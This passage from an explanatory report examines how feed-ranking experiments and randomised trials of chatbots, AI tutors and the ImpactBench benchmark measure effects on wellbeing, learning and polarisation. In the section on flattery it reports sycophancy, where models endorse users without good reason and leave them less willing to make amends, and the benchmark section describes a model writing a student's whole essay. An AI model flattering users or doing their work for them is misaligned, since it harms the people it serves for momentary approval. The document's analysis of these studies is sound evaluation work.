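4. It sends the 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores to the user's phone.

The user's response then becomes data for later predictions. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day and spends about 1.8 hours on the app.

A simple scoring rule, with invented weights, might be:

**Score = predicted seconds watched + 20 × chance of a like + 60 × chance of a share**

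Suppose the system scores each post by adding the predicted viewing time in seconds, 20 times the probability of a like, and 60 times the probability of a share. If it predicts that a user will watch a recipe for 12 seconds, with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a share, the recipe scores 12 + 2 + 1.2 = 15.2. An angry argument with a predicted viewing time of 18 seconds, a 3% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a share scores 18 + 0.6 + 3 = 21.6, so it appears first. The score doesn't account for how the argument makes the user feel.

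### What company tests can detect

Companies usually try out a change to a feed with an *A/B test*, which randomly selects the users who get the new version. This is a randomised trial, and it detects small changes in use very well because the app logs everyone's activity. To learn about mood or friendships, the company has to run a survey, which many users will ignore. Advertising revenue also depends on use, so the company has a strong reason to prioritise use.

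Many A/B tests are short, so they can miss effects that build up as users adjust. The two groups also share a platform, so if the new version makes its users angrier, their posts may reach the control group and make the measured difference too small. A test on a small share of users also can't show how people who post for a living would adapt if everyone had the new version.

### Hiding like counts on Instagram

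Leaked documents from Facebook (now Meta) show the results of Project Daisy, an experiment in which the company did ask about wellbeing. The project hid like counts on other people's posts but let users see the counts on their own. The company wanted to make users, especially teenagers, less anxious about how many likes they got. Fortune (2019) reports that Instagram began testing the idea in Canada in May 2019 and later extended the test to six more countries.

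The Harvard Kennedy School discussion paper *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* describes a larger test, which covered 12% of Instagram's monthly users for six weeks at the end of 2019. The company also surveyed users before, during and after a parallel A/B test. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) adds the result for overall wellbeing, from a slide that employees showed to Mark Zuckerberg.

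| Outcome | Result of hiding like counts |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Down 1.0% (give or take 0.9) |
| Clicks on advertisements | Down 0.9% (give or take 0.3) |
| Time on the app | Down overall, with no clear change among teenagers |
| Concern about likes | Down |
| Feeling worse after comparing oneself with others | Down 2% |
| Overall wellbeing | No movement seen |

The discussion paper concludes that Daisy had positive effects on teenagers' wellbeing, which is hard to reconcile with the last row. Users worried less about likes and said the change was good for them. But worry about likes is a small part of anyone's life, so an improvement in it may be too small to shift a general measure of wellbeing. The 2% figure is also unreliable, because about 100,000 people answered the survey the first time and only 15,000 of them answered it again.

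The company's researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram but called the decision "a judgment call", which suggests that nobody had agreed beforehand how much revenue a given fall in anxiety was worth. The researchers recommended dropping Daisy on Facebook, where teenagers had responded much as they did on Instagram but made up only about 5% of users. A later document included the option of blocking the Instagram launch because Daisy had missed its commercial targets. According to Wells and colleagues, senior executives argued for a launch, saying it would make the company look good.

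Instagram released the feature in May 2021 as an option that users had to switch on. The Wire quotes the company as saying that some people had found hidden counts beneficial and others annoying. Making the feature optional may be a reasonable compromise, but the company had tested hiding the counts by default. Its results are therefore a poor guide to the released version, which did nothing for teenagers who never switched it on.

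### The 2020 election experiments

Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran some of the largest experiments on feeds and political attitudes. They put some Facebook and Instagram users' feeds in chronological order. In other experiments they cut reshared posts, showed people less from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or the other political attitudes the researchers measured.

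Drastic steps, such as switching to a chronological feed or quitting Facebook altogether, did reduce use and engagement, by roughly 20% to 50% according to Luo and colleagues. A fall that large would be a commercial disaster for a company, although in the same experiments political scientists saw no effect on the outcomes they studied.

The null results apply only to the changes the researchers tried. They don't show that ranking has no influence on attitudes, because no one had yet tested most ways to rank a feed. In an experiment on X (formerly Twitter) published in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts down people's feeds for ten days. Stray and colleagues report that this narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

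### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues then tested five new algorithms on three platforms, for much longer and without needing the platforms' cooperation. Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened Facebook, X or Reddit, it sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which reordered them and sometimes added or removed posts. The control group's posts went through the same server unchanged and with the same delay, so slower loading could not explain a difference between the groups.

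The researchers chose the first two algorithms themselves and the other three through a competition:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same, and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
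- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with others that a language model rated as valuable to both Republicans and Democrats.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through a presidential election, with a main sample of 9,386 people. They answered surveys when they joined, and the researchers invited them to answer again just before the election and just before the inauguration. The researchers preregistered ten primary outcomes but later merged two of them, meaningful connections and experiences on the platforms, into one index. They measured negative emotions only through a question inside the feed. Few people answered it, and their answers showed no effect.

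The table gives the other results, averaged over the five algorithms. The intervals come from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | −0.027 SD | −0.051 to −0.003 | Better |
| Experiences on the platforms | −0.038 SD | −0.062 to −0.014 | Worse |
| Wellbeing | −0.003 SD | −0.040 to +0.034 | Unclear |
| News knowledge | −0.024 SD | −0.114 to +0.066 | Unclear |
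| Empathy for the other party | +0.012 SD | −0.043 to +0.067 | Unclear |
| Support for political violence | +0.020 SD | −0.015 to +0.055 | Unclear |
| Belief that the other party supports violence | +0.018 SD | −0.035 to +0.071 | Unclear |
| Minutes a day on Facebook | −0.37 | −0.62 to −0.11 | Less use |
| Minutes a day on Reddit | −0.20 | −0.34 to −0.05 | Less use |
| Minutes a day on X | +0.32 | +0.17 to +0.47 | More use |

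The changes in minutes look tiny because participants spent little time on these sites in the browser. They amount to about 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X.

### How the verdict depends on the outcome

A company that judged the new algorithms by use would adopt them on X but not on Facebook or Reddit, while one that cared only about polarisation would adopt them on all three. Users' answers about their past two weeks on the platforms would be a reason to hesitate, and the wellbeing results alone would give no reason to act either way.

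The evidence that experiences got worse is stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell. Stray and colleagues describe no correction for testing several outcomes. The p-value is about 0.002 for experiences and about 0.02 for polarisation, so only the result for experiences would pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 for ten outcomes. The researchers summarise the harm as more reports of negative experiences, but the index also includes questions about meaningful connections and learning something useful, so part of the decline could come from fewer good experiences.

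The fall in polarisation is also hard to interpret. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points from about 40, which Stray and colleagues equate to reversing two and a half years of rising polarisation. Roughly half the change in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would call an improvement, and neither half of the change was statistically significant by itself.

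A finding of "no effect" also rules out larger harms for some outcomes than for others. If the researchers had treated the survey outcomes as guardrails with a margin of 0.05 SD, wellbeing would have passed, because the data rule out a fall of more than 0.04 SD. News knowledge could have fallen by as much as 0.11 SD, so it would have failed, even though one of the algorithms was meant mainly to teach people the news.

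The separate results for each algorithm make the choice more complicated. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Algorithm | Polarisation (SD) | Experiences (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
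| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

Add News did best on polarisation, by a very small margin. The second algorithm in the table did almost as well without clearly worsening people's experiences, and it increased use of X, so it looks like the best candidate for a further trial. An evaluation that measured only polarisation would have given no reason to prefer it to Add News.

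### Drop-out, phones and pooling

The researchers preregistered the decision to pool the five algorithms, and pooling gave them more statistical power. The average is a fair summary of the effects on polarisation, because all five estimates have the same sign. But a platform would install a single algorithm, and the average hides how their effects on time spent on X differ: Diverse Approval cut it by half a minute a day, while the other four increased it.

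There also seems to be a problem with the published averages for platform use, which are almost identical to the averages for the two bridging algorithms alone. A simple average of all five algorithms' effects on use of X is about +0.13 minutes a day, less than half the reported +0.32. The published averages may therefore cover only the two bridging algorithms.

Drop-out was heavy. The researchers screened over 250,000 people, and 17,095 installed the extension. Of the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and formed the main sample, 3,739 answered the final survey. Early drop-out can't have biased the comparison much, because every participant saw an unaltered feed for the first two weeks. The treated and control groups later answered surveys at nearly the same rate. The comparison is probably fair for people willing to keep a research extension for months, and less informative about everyone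 else.

The extension also had no effect on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Stray and colleagues reasonably argue that this made the fall in polarisation look smaller than it would be if a platform changed every feed. By the same argument, it made the decline in experiences look smaller too. People who disliked their new Facebook feed could also have switched to their phones, so part of the measured fall in use could be a shift between devices.

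Users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, according to industry experience the researchers cite, so six months is long enough to observe lasting effects on them. But the experiment couldn't show how politicians and journalists would change what they write if a platform rewarded different posts. Stray and colleagues expect those changes to help. That is plausible, but people might also learn to write posts that score well as "compassionate" without being compassionate.

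### The sleep-reminder campaign

The clearest example of an intervention having the opposite of its intended effect comes from the Chinese video app. In spring 2022 the company recruited 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. The campaign was partly public relations, but the company also ran it as an experiment, randomly assigning 10% of its users to the campaign. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group.

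The intervention was very small. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a constant to the scores of the reminder videos for users in the campaign group, which made a reminder more likely to appear. It stopped adding the constant once a user had received a reminder. The app shows a typical user about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed at most one of them.

During the campaign, viewing between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the campaign group than in the control group, and total time on the app was 2.18% higher. These figures cover everyone in the campaign group, although only 18.5% of them received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the whole effect came from people who got a reminder because of the campaign, their night-time viewing nearly doubled. An effect that large from one video of under thirty seconds is a good reason to replicate the study.

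The reminders may have reduced night-time viewing by about 2% among users who had not opened the app at night in the week before the campaign, but this difference could easily be chance.

### How the recommender learned from the campaign

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign accidentally taught the ranking system what its users wanted. Their explanation has five steps:

1. The system underestimates how much some users like celebrity videos, so it rarely shows them any.
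2. Because those users rarely see such videos, they have few chances to reveal their interest, and the mistake persists.
3. The campaign puts a celebrity in front of them, and they watch.
4. The system uses these responses to update its picture of each user.
5. After the campaign ends, it offers videos that suit them better, so they stay longer.

The second step needs some explanation, since a system that learns constantly ought to correct its own mistakes. In the researchers' model, changing the ranking has a cost, so the system does it only when its estimate of a user's taste has moved far enough. New evidence moves the estimate part of the way towards the truth:

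**new estimate = old estimate + w × (true preference − old estimate)**

Here *w* is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the evidence is better. As an invented example, suppose celebrity videos should ideally make up 10% of a user's feed, but the system's estimate is 2%, and it changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than 3 percentage points. Ordinary use provides weak evidence, with *w* = 0.1, so the estimate rises by only 0.8 points and the feed stays the same. The campaign provides better evidence, with *w* = 0.5, so the estimate rises by 4 points, to 6%, and the system changes the feed.

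The data fit this account fairly well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% larger for treated users than for the control group, and anime's share was 2.5% larger. Books lost 2.4% of their share and cars 1.8%. The categories that gained most tended to be ones celebrity fans already saw a lot of. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the campaign's ranking system doesn't control, did not change.

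Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Celebrity entertainment's share rose only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than that of games, which is odd if the system had detected a hidden taste for celebrities. The researchers also expected the largest change among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

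The videos may instead have worked as advertisements that made people fonder of the app, and Luo and colleagues concede that they can't fully exclude this. The extra viewing could also have partly caused the change in the feed, if people awake at 3 a.m. prefer games to books. Randomisation establishes that the campaign increased viewing, but not why. The learning mechanism is the most plausible explanation, but testing it directly would require running the same campaign while preventing the system from training on the responses.

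### What a shorter test would have missed

If the company had counted only how many people received a reminder, the campaign would have looked like a success, since it reached about eight times the share of users who saw one without it. Anyone who checked night-time viewing during the campaign would have noticed the harm at once, but not how long it lasted. The weekly analysis, which gives a slightly smaller effect for the first week than the daily one, shows a slow decline:

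| Difference from control group | Campaign week | One week later | Four weeks later | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing between 1 and 5 a.m. | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total time on the app | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No clear difference |

If the control group's viewing stayed roughly level, about three-quarters of the extra night-time viewing in those nine weeks happened after the campaign. A test that ended with the campaign would have missed that viewing and the lasting change in what the app recommended.

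Any well-meant message shown in a feed could have the same kind of off-target effect. Suppose a platform shows a sad teenager a video about coping with depression, and she watches it to the end. The ranking system might then show her more videos about depression, few of them from charities. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a test that counted only how many people finished the first video would not detect it.

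Evaluators can reduce the risk by following users for weeks after a campaign and recording both what the feed shows them and how long they watch. Where possible, they should also train a separate copy of the ranking system for each group. On the Chinese app, both groups shared one system, so the control group's feeds may have changed too. If they did, the true effect was larger than the measured one.

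Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or wellbeing. Time on one app in the small hours is only a surrogate for lost sleep, and some of the extra viewers may have been awake anyway, watching something else.

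## Trials of chatbots and AI tutors

Unlike the Chinese video company, researchers who test chatbots usually ask participants about their well-being. Their trials are much smaller than platform experiments, but many measure mood, loneliness and attachment to the product. The results depend heavily on what the comparison group did, so a chatbot that looks helpful compared with a waiting list could look useless compared with a chat about hobbies.

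### Personal advice from GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) tested the effects of a single chatbot conversation in a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Each person chose health, careers or relationships and was then randomly assigned to one of nine groups. Eight groups spent 20 minutes discussing a problem in their chosen area with GPT-4o. These groups differed only in the model's instructions, which might stress safety, ask for concrete steps or include the person's questionnaire answers. The ninth, a control group, talked to the same model about their hobbies.

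Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups reported that they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of controls. The controls also had advice to follow because GPT-4o makes suggestions even in a chat about hobbies, though fewer. Higher stakes didn't seem to deter people. Over 60% acted on advice that an automatic grader classed as high-stakes, based on how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse it was.

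These figures would count as a success for a company whose target metric was advice followed, but the trial found no improvement in wellbeing. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, the score was 0.09 points lower in the advice groups than among controls (95% interval from 0.15 to 0.03 lower). At follow-up, it was 0.02 points lower (interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher).

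So advice on a personal problem was no better for people than a chat about hobbies, and for a short time it was slightly worse. Because both groups talked to GPT-4o, the comparison couldn't detect any rise or fall in wellbeing that both kinds of conversation caused equally. Wellbeing returned to roughly its starting level in both groups, which makes a large shared effect less likely. But wellbeing also changes for other reasons over three weeks, and measuring that change would have required a group without a chatbot.

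At follow-up, people who followed the advice scored 0.11 points higher on wellbeing than people who did not. Among controls, who received suggestions about their hobbies, the same gap was 0.17 points. The 0.11-point gap is therefore more likely to reflect who acts on suggestions than any effect of the advice. Such people may already have been readier to change something in their lives, or may tend to give favourable answers.

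The researchers also looked for people who got much worse. On short questionnaires about depression and anxiety, about 6% to 8% of each group clearly deteriorated or crossed the threshold for a likely disorder, and the rates were similar with and without advice. But if the nine groups were equal in size, there were only about 256 controls, and a rough 95% interval for the difference would extend about 3 percentage points either way. The researchers could easily have missed a rise from 7% to 9%.

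The trial is also weak evidence about the users people worry about most, such as a teenager who confides in a chatbot every night for a year. It tested one conversation, mostly on fairly minor problems, with people who were not in crisis.

### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

In the main trial of *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged friendship with its users by using a *steering vector*, a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Adding the pattern while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

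The trait was relationship-seeking, which covers jokes, claims to have feelings, and signs of personal interest in the user. The researchers made five versions of one model, from very cold (a setting of −1) through unaltered (0) to very warm (+1). They randomly assigned which version each person got, whether the person discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

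The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. The first five rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | +5.4 to +9.5 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | +3.4 to +7.5 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 | −1.9 to +2.3 |
| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.5 | +1.4 to +3.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +3.2 to +8.5 |
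| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD | −0.05 to +0.05 SD |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD | −0.02 to +0.10 SD |

Users preferred the warm versions and felt a little better after talking to them, but after a month they were no healthier emotionally or socially. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points because they had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Companies often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, where a warm manner has the most appeal.

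By contrast, people with a warm version were more attached to it. They felt 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month. At the end of the trial, 44% of participants spent extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by their individual trends. About 23% grew sadder about the conversations ending while liking the chatbot less, which they describe as a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate rises to one more for every 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version are compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

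Counting affected individuals is a good idea, but "dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. Ratings vary by chance, so some people will show the pattern without any real change, and sadness rose for everybody in the last week because the trial was ending. The test for the figure of 23 was also one-sided, with a p-value of 0.025. A standard two-sided test would have put the result at the edge of significance.

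The topic of conversation had a clearer effect on health than warmth did. After a month, people who had discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 SD (95% interval 0.01 to 0.11). To find out whether emotional conversations did harm or political ones did good, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people in a second trial who had talked to the chatbot only once. The group that discussed emotional matters did about as well as the people in the second trial, and the group that discussed politics did 0.09 SD better than them.

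That suggests a missed benefit more than a harm, but it is much weaker evidence than the rest. Participants were not randomly assigned between the trials, and people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from people who sign up for a single session. The published interval for the 0.09 figure (0.08 to 0.25) is also so lopsided that one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

As in the advice trial, everyone in the main trial had a chatbot. A cold version of the same model is a good comparison for a company choosing its product's personality, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to talk to a chatbot at all.

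### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI gave 981 people a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The four outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use of it.

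The randomised differences had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more, in whatever form, were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more at the end of the month.

Only the first of these results comes from randomisation. Nobody assigned people to heavy or light use, so the second has the same weakness as comparing patients whose doctors did and didn't confirm a sepsis alert. Long conversations with a chatbot may make people lonely, but it is at least as plausible that people talk to the chatbot more during a lonely month. Adjusting for initial loneliness helps, but it can't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week. Surveys such as *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing, have the same problem.

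The null result means only that voice and topic made no detectable difference among people who all had a chatbot. To learn whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for example by asking some people to talk to a chatbot for five minutes a day, others for an hour and others not at all. A trial that takes AI assistants away from existing users comes closer to this design.

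### Flattery and personalisation

A chatbot can also affect people who never use it. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or endorse what they say without good reason. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments on its social effects. In one, by Cheng and colleagues, people who consulted a sycophantic model about a conflict became less willing to put things right with the other person. They also rated its answers more highly and were keener to use it again. In a longer experiment, by Ibrahim and colleagues, people became less satisfied with their interactions with other humans.

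If Cheng and colleagues had recorded only their participants' ratings, the sycophantic model would have looked better. They also measured willingness to apologise, but this is still a surrogate for apologising, since people don't always do what they intend. A fuller trial would ask the other person in the conflict a month later whether the participant had apologised, but that person is not a user and is hard to recruit.

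Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace the problem to how companies train models. Raters choose the response they prefer, and training makes similar responses more likely, so a model learns to please people in the moment. The researchers want companies to offer an optional mode trained and tested on delayed outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress towards a goal. Kirk and colleagues' finding that warmth loses its appeal within a month supports their proposal. However, regret arrives months later and has many causes, so it is a much noisier training signal than a rating.

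So far, personalisation has mostly strengthened these effects only slightly or not at all. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, giving the chatbot access to personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 points higher. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had no effect on health.

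Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a trial that focused on personalisation. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes getting relationship advice from a language model. One group's model had no information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile drawn from a long survey. Personalisation made no detectable difference to how close people felt to the model, how much they said they disclosed, whether they regretted disclosing it, or how many of the model's impossible suggestions they accepted in a test. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD, so it could have missed smaller ones.

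Another result that could matter more is that people in the first two groups ended the week less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than they began it. People whose model used the survey profile did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. At the end of the week, their comfort with asking experts, relative to asking chatbots, was 0.29 SD higher than in the group without personalisation. The similar difference for friends was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests.

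User ratings would miss a countervailing harm like reluctance to ask a person for help. The fall in comfort in the first two groups was measured against the same people's earlier answers. Every group used a chatbot, so something else about the study could have caused the fall, such as thinking about difficult relationships for five days. The difference between the groups is better evidence, but it shows only that one kind of chatbot reduced comfort less than another.

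Personalisation may not have caused the differences. After the first session, people in the group with conversation summaries were less inclined to take the model's advice than people in the group without personalisation, even though there were no earlier conversations to summarise yet. The only difference at that point was that the model had extra instructions on how to personalise, which probably changed its manner.

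### What a waiting list inflates

The most favourable results come from trials that put the comparison group on a waiting list. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot asks students how they feel and suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to either the app or a waiting list. Students with the app had to use it at least twice a week for six weeks.

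Students with the app improved more than the others, or declined less, on six measures: positive mood, loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing. The app had no clear effect on negative mood, depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in their studies. The largest reported gap was in positive mood, which was 0.33 SD higher with the app by the sixth week.

The evidence for any one of these benefits is weak. The p-values for the six trends all lie between 0.02 and 0.04, and the researchers tested at least twelve outcomes. Correcting for twelve tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would leave none of the six significant. However, six measures moved in the same direction, which is unlikely if the app had no effect on students' answers. It is unclear whether the app changed how students felt or only how they filled in the questionnaire. Two of the researchers work for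 the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares.

Any trial with a comparison group accounts for the many people who get better on their own, but when that group is a waiting list, other things can still affect the result. People who receive an app may feel hopeful, or give the answers they think the researchers want. They also spend a little time each day thinking about their lives, which might help regardless of what the app tells them. People on the waiting list may put off looking for help elsewhere because they expect to get some soon.

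In this invented example, the numbers are points of improvement on a depression questionnaire:

| Source of improvement | Chatbot | Waiting list | Daily diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery over time | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hope, attention and routine | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Putting off other help | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| What the chatbot says | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **2** | **5** |

The chatbot appears to have a benefit of 4 points compared with a waiting list and 1 point compared with a diary. The benefit would be 3 points compared with people who got nothing and expected nothing.

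A diary is an example of an *active control*, an activity that takes similar time and raises similar hopes but lacks the component being tested. It is the right comparison for learning whether the conversation itself helps, but it may be the wrong one for judging the product's total effect, because it subtracts any real improvement that comes from hope and routine. It can also hide harms. If a chatbot and a diary both take half an hour a day from time with friends, comparing them won't reveal the loss.

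For an all-cause evaluation, the best comparison is usually with whatever people would have done without the product, such as phoning a relative, seeing a doctor or doing very little. A waiting-list control is similar, except that participants are promised help later. Researchers should include both kinds of control group if they can afford to.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6.1 points among people with the chatbot and 2.6 points among people on a waiting list. Over two-fifths of the improvement therefore happened without Therabot, which shows why a comparison group is necessary. The other 3.5 points are a large benefit if Therabot's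 conversations produced them, but a waiting-list design can't show how much came from hope and attention. A 2026 trial of a different chatbot in perinatal care, which covers pregnancy and the months after birth, found no benefit.

Some companies publish results with no control group. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of people using Ash, a mental health chatbot, with their own earlier answers. Any improvement measured this way would include recovery that would have happened over time without the chatbot. They fairly criticize earlier research for mostly measuring symptoms and rarely checking for harms such as an inflated view of oneself. All but one of the researchers are affiliated with the company behind Ash.

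Trials with active controls have been less encouraging. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 first-year university students. Each day, one group talked to a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, another texted a fellow student they didn't know, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal. But after two weeks, only the students who had texted another person were less lonely, and the chatbot had reduced loneliness no more than the journal had.

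*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games over three weeks and found no significant effect on people's social lives. Both trials were small, with fewer than 100 people in each group. At that size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 SD. Adjusting for people's starting scores makes a trial more sensitive, but the companion chatbot trial could still have missed a benefit the size of the one reported for Flourish.

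The students in the loneliness trial were also surrounded by potential friends. A chatbot might do more for a housebound widower, who may not have a stranger to text. The researchers make a similar point about isolated older people.

### AI tutors and exam results

All of these trials rely on participants' reports of their own feelings, and participants know whether they had the chatbot. Education trials can use marks from an exam taken without the tutor, which depend much less on how students feel about the help they received.

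Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave Turkish high school students access to GPT-4 during maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without one, but scored 17% worse than them on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm to exam scores, but didn't improve them. A company that measured only practice scores would have concluded that both versions helped students learn.

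Three trials published in 2026 used results from outside the product, and they disagree:

| Trial | What students got | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Eight weeks of teacher-led sessions with a Gemini tutor | Maths scores up 0.26 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | Khan Academy with an AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools | Small gains, much like those without the AI tutor |
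| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | Access to a tutor in university courses taught by 30 instructors | Final grades down 0.37 SD |

A student who would otherwise rank exactly in the middle of the class would overtake about 10% of the other students with a gain of 0.26 SD and fall behind about 14% of them with a loss of 0.37 SD.

Differences in how students used the tutors may explain much of the disagreement between the trials. In Sierra Leone, a teacher led the sessions, so the trial measured the combined effect of the tutor and the teaching. In Tennessee, students seldom opened the tutor, so the trial is good evidence about the effect of providing one but weak evidence about the effect of using it. At the university, students may have let the tutor do work they would have learned from, as the Turkish students seem to have done, but the fall in grades isn't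 enough to establish the cause.

The loss at the university may also be smaller than it looks. Students in the same class share a teacher and a marking style, so 30 of them provide less information than 30 unrelated students. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of students by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the class size and *ρ* is the share of the variation in grades that lies between classes. Suppose a trial gives a tutor to 15 classes of 30 students, compares them with 15 other classes, and finds a *ρ* of 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 450 students in each group provide only as much information as about 115 unrelated students. Such a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.37 SD and would usually miss an effect half that size. A real trial with 30 instructors could well be similarly imprecise, in which case luck may have exaggerated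 the loss.

In Sierra Leone, the stronger students gained most. The average score rose, but the gap between the best and worst students presumably widened too, which many teachers would consider an off-target harm. An exam in one subject also doesn't measure effects on the others. A student who finishes her maths homework faster might spend the extra time on history or sleep, while one who has to attend extra tutoring sessions might neglect both. The closest equivalent to all-cause mortality in education is probably a student's results in all courses, including those without the tutor. Schools already record these results, so including them in a trial would cost very little.

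### Whether automatic scores predict outcomes

Trials take months, and companies release new models more often than that. It is much quicker to have one language model play the user and another grade the conversation. ImpactBench, the benchmark with 809 metrics of a model's influence on wellbeing, works like this:

1. A language model drafts each metric from expert submissions or existing tests, and experts review it. One metric might be whether the model invites users to reason for themselves.
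2. Another model writes scenarios for it, such as a learner choosing between a design course and a programming course.
3. A third model plays the learner for up to six messages and presses for a direct answer, trying to make the chatbot fail.
4. A fourth model reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred.

The results vary a great deal by subject. These are averages for the ten models that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested:

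| Area | Showed the desirable behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skills | 45.9% | 16.3% |

Models did worst on learning, mostly because they did students' work for them. One model refused to invent references for a student's psychology essay but had already written the entire essay. The trial in Turkey suggests that this kind of failure matters, so a benchmark that detects it is useful. But because the simulated users push so hard for a failure, the scores don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter one.

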